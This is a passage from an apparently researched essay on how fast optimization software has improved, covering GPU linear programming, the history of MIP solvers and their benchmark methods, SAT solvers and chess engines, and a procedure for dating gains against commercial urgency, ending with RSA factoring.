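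Researchers made progress on LP by choosing a method that suits GPUs. Their program cuPDLP uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each constraint. At every step it raises the prices of constraints that the plan violates and shifts the plan in response. The main work is multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a GPU can divide among its cores. Unlike a barrier method, it does not need to factorize a system of equations, but it usually takes many more steps.

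The best independent evidence comes from Mittelmann's public benchmarks. A version called cuPDLP-C earned a top ranking on his LP benchmark when he ran it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Huang and colleagues caution that GPU solvers generally work to a tolerance of about one part in 10,000, much looser than conventional solvers normally use. They consider the approach most promising for very large problems and for problems that are not numerically delicate.

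These results do not cleanly measure a gain in software efficiency, because the hardware and the accuracy of the answer change along with the program. The saving can be real for a user who needs only an approximate answer, but a user who needs an exact corner solution has to add the time for crossover. Rewriting the GPU program cuPDLP from Julia into C made it 50 percent faster, which is a purer software gain.

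The GPU work is another example of a software gain that depends on hardware, since a method that takes many simple steps becomes competitive only when thousands of cores share each step. A test that ran old and new LP programs only on a 2001 processor would have missed this gain.

### How MIP solvers work

Most MIP solvers begin by ignoring the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. This gives an ordinary linear program, the LP relaxation, which is much easier to solve. If its solution has whole numbers where required, the solver is finished. If the bakery is deciding how many ovens to buy and the relaxation's solution is 3.5, branch-and-bound creates two smaller problems, one allowing at most three ovens and the other requiring at least four, and solves the relaxation of each.

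The relaxation of a branch also gives an upper limit on the value of any whole-number plan in it. If the solver already has a whole-number plan worth $10,000 and the relaxation of some branch is worth only $9,500, the solver can discard that branch. It also discards branches that contain no permitted plan and keeps splitting the rest.

Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. In a small example adapted from Bixby's slides, x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative, and the goal is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1. The relaxation gives x + y = 0.5. Branching on x leads to an endless search, because y can always adjust to bring the total back to 0.5. But dividing the constraint by two gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and since x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 0, which solves the problem immediately.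 The difficulty arose in a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables, where a solver examined 32 million points of the search tree over 1.4 days without improving either its best solution or its limit.

Neither cutting planes nor branching works well alone on hard problems. Linderoth and Lodi's *MILP Software* explains that methods using only cutting planes generally approach the answer slowly, and that too many cuts make the linear programs large and numerically unreliable. Modern solvers combine the two in branch-and-cut, adding enough cuts to shrink the search tree and then branching.

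### Thirty years of theory and one release

Cutting planes are almost as old as linear programming. In 1954 Dantzig and two colleagues used them to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and in the late 1950s Ralph Gomory published general methods for generating cuts. Many more results followed in the 1970s. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg added cuts and preprocessing to the commercial code MPSX/370 and solved practical problems that had seemed intractable. In 1987 Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same for a broader class of problems with another commercial code, SCICONIC.

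Vendors nevertheless kept their 1970s methods, and Bixby attributes the gains in commercial MIP codes before the late 1990s to faster machines and better LP algorithms.

CPLEX 6.5 ended this stagnation in 1998 with a more than tenfold gain. Bixby's slides label the jump "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Solvers of this generation used about nine families of cuts and tried a dozen heuristics, or quick methods for finding good solutions, before branching.

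They also used many small techniques for tightening a problem. Suppose a warehouse can serve ten customers, each of whom orders up to 100 units. A modeler might limit total shipments to 1,000y, where y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. In the relaxation, y can be a fraction, so the plan can ship 100 units to one customer by opening a tenth of the warehouse. If the solver replaces the constraint with ten separate ones, each limiting one customer's shipments to 100y, shipping those 100 units requires opening the whole warehouse. Both versions allow the same whole-number plans, but the second gives a much more realistic relaxation.

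A supply-chain model shows the effect of such techniques over a decade. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, solved it in 3,466 seconds after examining 489,870 points of the search tree. CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, added 215 cuts, examined 12 points and found the same answer in 0.63 seconds. Bixby's slides do not state whether both runs used the same computer, but faster hardware could not have reduced the number of points examined.

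Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, which date from 1960, were among the oldest ideas in the backlog and proved especially valuable. Huang and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cut at a time. The solver slowed the most when they removed Gomory's cuts.

### Why the ideas went unused

Bixby blames the stagnation in MIP partly on the success of the older programs. The codes of the early 1970s made MIP commercially useful for the first time and then became dominant. Vendors had working products and customers, and the benefits of a rewrite were uncertain.

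The design of those products also made experiments difficult. A branch-and-cut solver has to add constraints and re-solve a linear program many times, but outside programmers could not easily call the strongest LP codes from their own software. Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, who used MPSX in their work on the traveling salesman problem, complained that it was poorly suited to adding constraints. From its first versions, CPLEX offered its LP solver as a library of callable routines, and this became the standard design.

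LP solvers also had to become faster and more reliable before cuts could be useful. After a solver adds a cut, the dual simplex method can usually restart from the previous solution. In 1994, a more mature version of that method in CPLEX 3.0 made the MIP solver nearly 5.5 times faster, the second-largest gain between releases in Bixby's tests. Some of the old theory was therefore less useful in 1980 than in 1998, because the LP software it needed did not yet exist.

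Many researchers also thought Gomory's cuts were useless in practice, because early attempts had relied on them alone. Linderoth and Lodi credit Egon Balas and colleagues with showing that the cuts work well inside a branch-and-cut program. That work dates from the mid-1990s, so part of the supposed thirty-year backlog of theory had been ready for use for only a few years.

Finally, the techniques are more effective together. Koch and colleagues point out that one simplification can make another possible, so the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. A vendor that tested only one new idea might have seen too little benefit to continue, though there is no record of such a test in the sources.

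Technical obstacles cannot explain the whole delay. The two modified commercial codes had shown good results in the 1980s, and MINTO, a research program from Georgia Tech, was using cuts systematically by about 1991. CPLEX had a callable LP library when it released its first MIP solver in 1991, and a mature dual simplex method by 1994, but the large release came four years later. Engineering time and commercial priorities probably explain much of that four-year gap.

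### Why the same versions give 29,000 and 68

In late 2007 Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on 1,892 practical mixed-integer programming problems. He recompiled every version for a bank of identical computers and set a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the eleven average speedups between successive versions to get a total speedup of 29,530. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared version 1.2 directly with version 11.0 on 1,734 problems and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. The two results differ by a factor of more than 400.

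The time limit lowers the direct result because it caps the speedup on every problem the old version failed to finish. On a set of 1,852 problems, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0 percent within 30,000 seconds, while CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1 percent. If the researcher counts both times as 30,000 seconds, problems that neither version solved lower the average further because they show no gain. The solution rates suggest that Lodi's set contained several hundred such problems.

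Chaining the releases can raise the result, because the set of problems changes at each link. For each pair of versions, Bixby kept only the problems that at least one of the two had solved. Consider an invented case with two problems, three versions and the same time limit:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Problem B | Unsolved | Unsolved | 300 seconds |

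The first comparison gives a factor of 100, using only problem A because neither version 1 nor version 2 solved problem B. The second uses both problems, with factors of 1 and 100, and their geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two results gives 1,000. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 for each problem, so the average is also 100. The chained figure is ten times higher, although neither problem shows a measured gain above 100.

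The chained figure could still be more accurate. If version 1 would have needed 3 million seconds for problem B, the real gain on that problem was 10,000-fold, and the geometric mean over both problems was 1,000-fold. The available times are not enough to tell which figure is more accurate. For CPLEX, the direct figure is best read as a low estimate, and the chained figure as an estimate for a changing set of problems that became harder over time.

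Chained results also change when someone repeats the test. Bixby's 2012 history reports a 16.2-fold gain from version 1.0 to 5.0 of Gurobi, the solver he helped create after CPLEX. His 2015 slides report 12.8-fold for the same versions, and his 2017 slides report 9.3-fold.

The table below lists these estimates alongside two other direct comparisons that Koch and colleagues cite. The doubling times come from the formula introduced earlier.

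| Versions | Years | Method | Software speedup | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 | 1991–2007 | Chained | 29,530 | 1.1 |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 | 1991–2007 | Direct | 67.9 | 2.6 |
| CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0 | 1997–2002 | Direct | 12 | 1.4 |
| CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5 | 2002–2012 | Direct | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0 | 2009–2017 | Chained | 43.2 | 1.5 |

The direct comparisons suggest that progress was fast while CPLEX was incorporating the backlog and slower afterward. Version 6.5, released between 1997 and 2002, could by itself account for most of the 12-fold gain in that period. Time limits weaken the comparison with the next decade, however. CPLEX 8.0 ran out of time on 732 of 2,928 problems, compared with 87 for version 12.5, so the 4.7-fold gain measured for that decade is too low. On problems that were hard for the older version, the average gain was 78.6-fold.

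The choice of method also affects whether software or hardware appears to have contributed more. Bixby multiplied the CPLEX and Gurobi figures to get a software speedup of over 1.3 million times since 1991. He concluded that current software on a 1991 computer would beat 1991 software on a current computer by a factor of about 300, which implies a hardware speedup of about 4,300 times. If Lodi's 67.9 replaces the chained CPLEX figure, the software speedup falls to about 2,900 times, somewhat less than the hardware speedup.

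Forecasters who use MIP as evidence should therefore check whether their figure comes from a chained or a direct comparison. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes a doubling time of 13 months, which matches Bixby's chained result, but the direct comparison of the same versions implies 2.6 years.

### MIP solvers in 2025 and 2026

By 2015 solvers could handle most practical problems, but far from all. Bixby ran Gurobi 6.5 on 3,550 problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds. It found a solution and proved it was the best possible for 75 percent of them. For another 14 percent it found a solution within 10 percent of the theoretical limit, and for 3 percent it found no solution at all. The problems came from Gurobi's own collection, which may contain an unusually large share of difficult cases.

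Development has continued since then, with Gurobi releasing version 12.0 in November 2024 and FICO releasing Xpress 9.6 in April 2025. Clautiaux and Ljubić (2025), in *Last fifty years of integer linear programming*, write that modern solvers can find the best solution within seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade earlier. This comparison does not separate the contribution of software from that of hardware.

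The most visible recent change is the arrival of Chinese companies. In 2019 Cardinal Operations released its solver COPT, which handled only LP until it added MIP in 2021. Huawei followed with OptVerse in 2021 and TAYLOR in 2024. Huang and colleagues report that these three solvers hold the top places on Mittelmann's benchmark based on MIPLIB 2017, and that COPT and OptVerse lead both of his main LP benchmarks. COPT had ranked first in LP from its initial release.

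CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi no longer take part in the rankings. Alibaba's MindOpt, which had ranked third on both LP benchmarks, also withdrew in December 2024. The public results therefore cannot show whether the new leaders are faster than the best older products. They also compare solvers available at the same time, so a change of leader does not measure how much faster the field has become.

GPUs have so far helped MIP less than LP. The linear programs in different branches of a search tree need very different amounts of work, which makes it hard to keep thousands of cores busy. Large numbers of conventional processors have also had limited success with the hardest problems. The research program ParaSCIP used up to 80,000 supercomputer cores and solved 14 previously unsolved problems from two editions of MIPLIB.

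## SAT solvers and chess engines: gains driven by competition

MIP vendors left published ideas unused for years, but developers of SAT solvers and chess engines competed in regular public contests, where they could lose first place to a rival with a new idea. SAT solvers also had industrial users, notably in chip design. Chess engines had far less commercial value, so their progress shows what competition can achieve when little money depends on the result.

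### How a SAT solver works

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that satisfy every clause in a formula. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Chip designers can write a circuit as such a formula and add the claim that its output is wrong. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the circuit cannot produce that error.

This small formula has four variables and five clauses:

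- Clause 1: A, or B
- Clause 2: not A, or not C, or D
- Clause 3: not A, or not C, or not D
- Clause 4: not A, or C, or D
- Clause 5: not A, or C, or not D

In the early 1990s the dominant method was DPLL, named after the initials of its inventors. It guesses a value, fills in any values that the clauses then force, and reverses its latest guess when it reaches a dead end. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which also records the cause of each dead end as a new clause. On this formula a CDCL solver might proceed as follows:

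1. It guesses that A is true. Clause 1 now holds, and the other clauses force nothing yet.
2. It guesses that B is true, which also forces nothing.
3. It guesses that C is true. Clause 2 now requires D to be true and clause 3 requires D to be false, so this is a dead end.
4. It traces the contradiction back to the guesses about A and C. B played no part. The solver adds the clause "not A, or not C".
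5. It returns to the point where only A had a value, skipping B. The new clause makes C false. Clause 4 then requires D to be true and clause 5 requires D to be false. This time the only cause is A, so the solver adds the clause "not A".
6. It sets A to false. Clause 1 makes B true, and every clause now holds.

The CDCL solver reached two dead ends. A plain DPLL solver making the same guesses would reach four, because it would try both values of C with B true and then again with B false. If both solvers guessed 20 irrelevant variables between A and C, the DPLL solver would reach about two million dead ends, and the CDCL solver would still reach two.

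### The burst around 2000 and the chip industry

Clause learning first appeared in GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented in 1996. Chaff followed in 2001 with two improvements that most later solvers adopted. One was an efficient way to detect forced values by watching only two alternatives in each clause and ignoring the clause until one of them fails. The other was a quick rule for choosing the next guess, which favors variables involved in recent conflicts.

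In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) ran old and new solvers on 5,355 problems from past competitions. GRASP solved 795, slightly fewer than the 831 solved by Boehm1, a 1992 solver without clause learning. Chaff solved 1,715. GRASP's rule for choosing guesses was slow to compute, so clause learning, the central idea of modern SAT solving, brought little benefit on these problems until other researchers implemented it efficiently.

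Some evidence suggests that demand from chip designers encouraged this work. GRASP, Chaff and the 2002 solver BerkMin all appeared at conferences on electronic design, according to the references in *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023). *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) lists three early breakthrough applications. One is automated planning, and the other two concern chips: hardware verification and test pattern generation, which finds inputs that reveal faults in manufactured chips.

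This evidence shows which users the researchers had in mind, but not how much chipmakers spent on solvers or whether their demand rose shortly before 2001. The link between the burst and economic urgency is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared software and hardware progress by running solvers from 2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

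| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Best of the three old solvers on each problem | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Best of the three new solvers on each problem | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer did about as well as old software on the new one. The best single solver in each group solved 105 problems. Together, the new solvers on the old computer solved 124, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 134.

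These counts allow only a rough estimate of the software speedup. Koch and colleagues found that a 2019 desktop ran unchanged linear programming code about 20 times faster than an 870 MHz Pentium III. Adjusting for the clock speeds of the two computers in the Time Leap Challenge gives a hardware speedup of about 27 times. If software progress contributed about as much, SAT solvers also became about 27 times faster over 13 to 16 years, doubling in speed roughly every three years. The estimate is uncertain because SAT solvers depend heavily on memory and may have gained more or less from new hardware than the linear programming code did.

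How much a faster computer helped also depended on the software. Fichte and colleagues tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same style. His CDCL solver solved 30 problems on the old computer and 98 on one twenty years newer. His DPLL solver, which used an older method, solved six on each, probably because the search on the remaining problems was far too long for either machine.

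Some newer software outperforms older software only on newer hardware. MapleSat19 won the main 2019 contest but solved 72 problems on the 1999 computer, 33 fewer than the older Glucose. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning suit modern processors with large caches (fast memory next to the processor cores).

The choice of problems probably favored the old solvers. Fichte and colleagues needed problems that would fit on a 1999 computer, so they passed over many of the enormous ones in recent competitions. *The SAT Museum*, by Biere and colleagues, calls the original experiment "bogus" because some old solvers gave wrong answers. The 2001 version of Chaff, for instance, took 0.1 seconds to declare that one formula could be true, although other solvers showed that it could not. The results in the table come from a revised version of the challenge, which checks the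 answers and leaves out that version of Chaff, and the contest was still close.

### The SAT Museum

Marques-Silva and Sakallah, who created GRASP, were among those who claimed that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for almost two decades. Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum partly to answer that claim.

The museum collects past competition winners and other important solvers. Its curators asked developers to search their old computers for lost code, and wrote almost 10,000 lines of patches to make the programs compile and run correctly. They then ran all the solvers on the same type of 2016 computer, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The table gives results for six solvers. The results for the 2011 problems come from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023).

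| Solver | 2011 competition (300 problems) | 2022 competition (400 problems) | Past competitions combined (5,355 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 235 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 | 3,953 |

The curators acknowledge an interest in the result, since they develop solvers or help run the competition. Developers also tune new solvers on problems from earlier competitions. The 2022 problems provide a partial check, because the 2021 winner could not have been tuned on those that were new that year. It solved 284 of the 2022 problems, 94 more than MiniSat.

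Biere and colleagues see slow improvement in SAT solvers in most years and a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when developers combined MiniSat with SatElite, a program that simplifies a formula before the search begins. A second jump appears in 2016 on the older sets of test problems and in 2019 on the 2021 and 2022 sets.

### Whether SAT progress has slowed

Raw counts of solved problems can suggest a slowdown even when solvers are still improving quickly, because the easy problems are solved first. One way to adjust for this is to measure the percentage by which each later solver reduced the number of unsolved problems. Of the 5,355 problems in the largest set, Chaff left 3,640 unsolved. Seven years later, MiniSat reduced that number by 36 percent. Lingeling reduced the remainder by 19 percent six years after that, and Kissat-MAB reduced it by another 26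 percent after seven more years. Progress therefore slowed after about 2008 but did not slow further, at least through 2021.

Later results are harder to interpret. SBVA-CaDiCaL won in 2023 by adding variables that let it rewrite groups of clauses more compactly. It solved 285 of that year's problems, against 232 for the 2022 winner. On the 2022 problems, however, the 2022 winner solved more, 281 to 272. Competitors must submit some of the test problems themselves, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams supplied problems that suited their techniques.

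In 2024 a new version of Kissat won every category of the SAT Competition's main track, with the runners-up "far behind" (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*). Its developers entered essentially the same program in 2025 (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*). It came second, solving 321 of 400 problems to the winner's 327 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). A year of work by its competitors had therefore produced only a small lead over a nearly unchanged program.

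The main-track winner in 2026 combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that helps solvers avoid checking equivalent possibilities more than once. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that the winner solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each on one core. A different solver could use 32 times as much processor time per problem, running on 800 cores for up to 200 seconds, and solved 301. More computation alone therefore solved few of the remaining problems. The 2026 competition also added sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

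### How chess engines search, and what Elo ratings measure

A chess engine searches possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a full search grows very quickly with depth. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains how engines reduce this work. Once an engine finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. This pruning, together with trying the likeliest refutations first, reduces the growth to about sixfold for each extra move by either side. Riskier shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, reduce it to less than twofold.

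The savings grow with search depth. Suppose an old engine examines 6ⁿ positions to look n moves ahead and a new engine examines 2ⁿ. The old engine examines 243 times as many positions as the new one at a depth of five, and 59,049 times as many at a depth of ten. Faster computers search more deeply, so the same software improvement reduces the number of positions by a larger factor on them.

Players' results determine their Elo ratings. For a player rated d points above an opponent, the formula is:

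expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A 200-point rating advantage gives an expected score of 76 points from 100 games.

To convert an Elo gain into an equivalent speedup, a researcher needs to know how many rating points the engine gains when its computing power doubles:

equivalent speedup = 2^(Elo gain ÷ Elo gain per doubling of computing power)

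A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling computing power adds 70 points. At that rate, a 150-point gain is equivalent to a speedup of 2^(150/70), or about 4.4 times. But the gain per doubling varies greatly with computing power. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, repeatedly halved the computation available to the engine Stockfish 8. The table averages the results over groups of four halvings.

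| Positions searched per move | Fall in rating | Average loss per halving | Speedup equal to a 150-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 points | About 75-fold |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 points | 2.8-fold |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 points | 1.6-fold |

A speedup calculated from ratings can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 25 if the researcher uses the wrong part of the curve. It is safer to give the weaker engine more computing power until the two engines score equally. This also avoids the exaggerated rating gains that matches between versions of the same program tend to produce. Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points stronger on a rating list that included many other engines.

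### Christiano's proposal

In his 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano divided progress in chess into three parts. These were better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches to separate the first part from the third:

- Run the old engine on a typical computer of its time, and find how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it.
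- Run the new engine on a typical modern computer, and find how much computing power the old engine needs to compete with it.

Suppose the new engine wins the first match with 1 percent of the old engine's computing power, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing power to compete in the second. The software gain is 100-fold at the old scale and 10,000-fold at the new one. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting the software to bigger computers.

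Christiano cautioned that the first match may underestimate what was possible, because programmers stopped trying to improve chess engines for slow machines. He also wanted both engines to have the same amount of memory as the original machines and to use no stored knowledge that only large computers could have produced.

### Hippke's results in both directions

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a modern chess engine, would play at Garry Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips.

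Hippke simulated the 486 in these games by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish could search. He kept its memory constant and used general processor ratings to match each limit to a year. When he repeated the work in 2021 using measured Stockfish speeds, the date moved to 1997. He warns that his matches between speed and year can be off by a factor of a few for machines this old, which could explain the three-year difference. Actual PC engines reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so the revised result still implies a gap of about nine years.

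The first study equates a gap of about ten years with a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. Hippke's later measurements are closer to the low end. Stockfish searched about 6,200 positions per second on a 1995 Pentium and 777,000 on a processor from the mid-2000s, a factor of 125. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, so software improvements from 2006 to 2016 were equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power, or a doubling about every 1.5 years.

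*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) covers Hippke's tests in the other direction. He first chose Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern version of Stockfish. A result like that cannot show how large the gap is, just as a run cut off by a time limit cannot show how long an old solver would have needed.

Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, which means the software's efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. Hardware at a similar price became about eight times faster over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 that much extra speed closed half of the 379-point rating gap, so Hippke credits software with 50 to 70 percent of the progress, depending on which rating list he uses. He tested only short games, with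 30 seconds or less per side.

Regan describes a 2014 test that suggests a similar pace. A new engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times faster. This implies that the software became more than 50 times as efficient in ten years, with a doubling time of less than 1.8 years.

These results do not complete Christiano's experiment. The two speedups involve different engines and different years, so their ratio would not isolate the effect of adaptation. That would require comparing the same old engine and the same new engine on both scales.

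### Stockfish's neural network

In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced much of its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Version 12 was the first to use it by default. Most moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate the many positions an engine searches, even on an ordinary processor.

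Hippke's 32-fold gain includes this change, since Stockfish 3 came before NNUE and Stockfish 13 came after it. He did not run the same test on Stockfish 11, the last version without the network, so his result does not show how much of the gain came from NNUE.

At least part of the improvement depended on newer hardware. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 PC had. Another asked how much strength it would lose on processors without instructions that perform many calculations at once. Training such networks also takes a lot of computation, so Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge learned this way or measure it separately.

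By July 2021 Stockfish 14 led a major rating list for fast games with 3,745 points. Ratings have become a poor measure of further progress because the best engines already draw so many games. Regan argues that ratings have a ceiling. If an engine can draw 20 percent of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player can score at most 90 percent against it, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. Hippke found that doubling the speed of Stockfish 8 near the top of its range added only 14 points, so a large gain in efficiency may look small on a rating list.

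### Comparing the two rates

| Comparison | Period of software progress | Approximate software speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Time Leap Challenge | 2003 to 2016–2019 | 27-fold, inferred from hardware | About 3 years |
| Chess, smartphone test | About 2004 to 2014 | More than 50-fold | Less than 1.8 years |
| Chess, at Kasparov's level | 2006 to 2016 | 100-fold | 1.5 years |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013 to 2021 | 32-fold | 1.6 years |

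Chess software seems to have improved about twice as fast as SAT software. The comparison is rough, because the SAT figure relies on a borrowed hardware factor, leaves out improvements before 2003, and uses problems small enough for a 1999 computer. Even so, chess software improved quickly without much economic urgency. Its doubling time is close to the 1.4 years that Bixby's figures imply for linear programming between 1988 and 2004, when airlines and other companies were paying for faster solvers.

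Chess engines have improved partly because their developers can easily measure progress. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of very fast games, so they can detect improvements too small for any user to notice. Hippke says that developers mainly want to win competitions to build their reputations. Stockfish is also open source, so many volunteers can contribute. Researchers have used its records to estimate the returns to research effort.

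The SAT competitions create similar incentives. Entrants to the main track must now publish their code and describe their methods, which makes it easy to build on a previous winner. Different teams extended MapleSAT to win in successive years, and the 2021 and 2022 winners both built on Kissat. For years the competitions also had a track for small changes to an established solver, because such changes had sometimes produced considerable gains.

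In these conditions, a useful published idea is unlikely to go unused for as long as cutting planes did in MIP. Competition seems to make improvements arrive in smaller steps instead of accumulating unused, though jumps still happen, as with SatElite's success in 2005.

### Selection bias

Critics of this evidence argue that researchers chose chess and SAT because progress in them was steady and easy to measure. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote that a field with a long, consistent record has had no single huge breakthrough. In other fields, one paper can reduce the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, or almost all the progress can come from hardware. An average from chess and SAT might therefore be a poor guide to AI.

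Christiano accepted part of this argument. He agreed that board games attracted early work because it was obvious how to start, and that SAT results depend heavily on the choice of problems. But he knew of very few enormous breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. In the cases he knew, the breakthrough had come before the problem mattered. He also argued that machine learning, like chess programming, advances through many small tricks. He said he would gladly study factoring and fields with large breakthroughs.

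The objection is stronger for forecasts of sudden jumps than for forecasts of average speed. Common tests and regular contests encourage steady progress by giving developers frequent feedback, and the tests also make a field's history easy to study. Jumps may therefore be rarer in the fields that researchers can measure than in other fields. Measured jumps can also be doubtful. The 2008 jump in chess ratings, which AI Impacts counted in its survey, may be a quirk of the Swedish rating list, since Hippke says that similar lists do not show it.

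Progress in Go may have been less steady. Another commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, a neural-network engine, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it barely searches ahead. The commenter said that older engines could not reach that level even on large computing clusters, and attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made it practical to train neural networks. If so, an old Go engine might never catch up even with more computing power, and no finite speedup factor would describe the change.

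A fairer sample would include fields chosen before anyone knew how much their software had improved, for example by their spending on computing. Chess and SAT are still evidence that, under steady competition, software can double in efficiency every one to three years for a decade or more. They cannot show how often software improves suddenly in fields that are measured less closely.

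## Timing the gains against the arrival of urgency

If money and effort make software improve faster, the gains should speed up after a problem becomes urgent. Checking this requires establishing separately when the problem became urgent and when the gains occurred. Integer factoring has the longest record of the cases below, and it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of dates and baseline.

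### A dating procedure

A forecaster should determine when the problem became urgent before looking at speed measurements. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever event came just before the gains. The best evidence is a dated sign of money or rivalry, such as a jump in spending, a contract, a prize or a new competitor's product. These signs seldom appear at the same time, so it helps to record both the earliest and the strongest.

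The next step is to estimate the earlier trend, preferably from at least three measurements made before the trigger, because two give a slope but don't show how much the pace normally varies. The delay is the time from the trigger until the software is clearly ahead of that trend. The forecaster has to decide in advance what counts as clearly ahead, for example a factor of two.

In this invented example, a scheduling program doubled in speed every four years until 2008, when an airline signed a large contract for a faster one. All runs use the same computer.

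| Year | Measured time (seconds) | Time on the old trend (seconds) | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 2004 | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 250 | 250 | 1.0 |
| 2010 | 100 | 177 | 1.8 |
| 2011 | 30 | 149 | 5.0 |
| 2012 | 12 | 125 | 10.4 |
| 2014 | 8 | 88 | 11 |
| 2018 | 4 | 44 | 11 |

The program's lead over its old trend passed a factor of two in 2011, so the delay after the 2008 contract was about three years. The lead almost stopped growing after 2012, so the burst of gains ended about four years after the contract. The program became 62.5 times faster between 2008 and 2018, but the old trend alone would have made it 5.7 times faster, so the contract can account for at most a factor of 11.

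Another useful figure is the time taken to achieve half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, meaning an improvement equal to the square root of the total factor. The square root of 62.5 is 7.9, and the program passed that in 2011, three years into the ten-year record. At a steady rate, it would have taken five years. This figure depends on when the record ends, so it should always appear with the record's length.

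### Factoring and the arrival of RSA

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA encryption in 1977. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can read messages encrypted with that key.

Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first public challenge to the same year, 1977, when *Scientific American* described RSA and printed a 129-digit number for readers to factor. In 1991 the RSA inventors' company published a list of numbers with larger cash prizes for factoring them, according to Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* The earliest sign of urgency is therefore from 1977 and the strongest public one from 1991.

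Factoring is an unusual case because RSA's users want it to stay slow. They fund factoring research mainly to learn how long their keys must be. Attackers would pay for faster methods but have good reason to hide them, so the public record may understate how quickly numbers could be factored.

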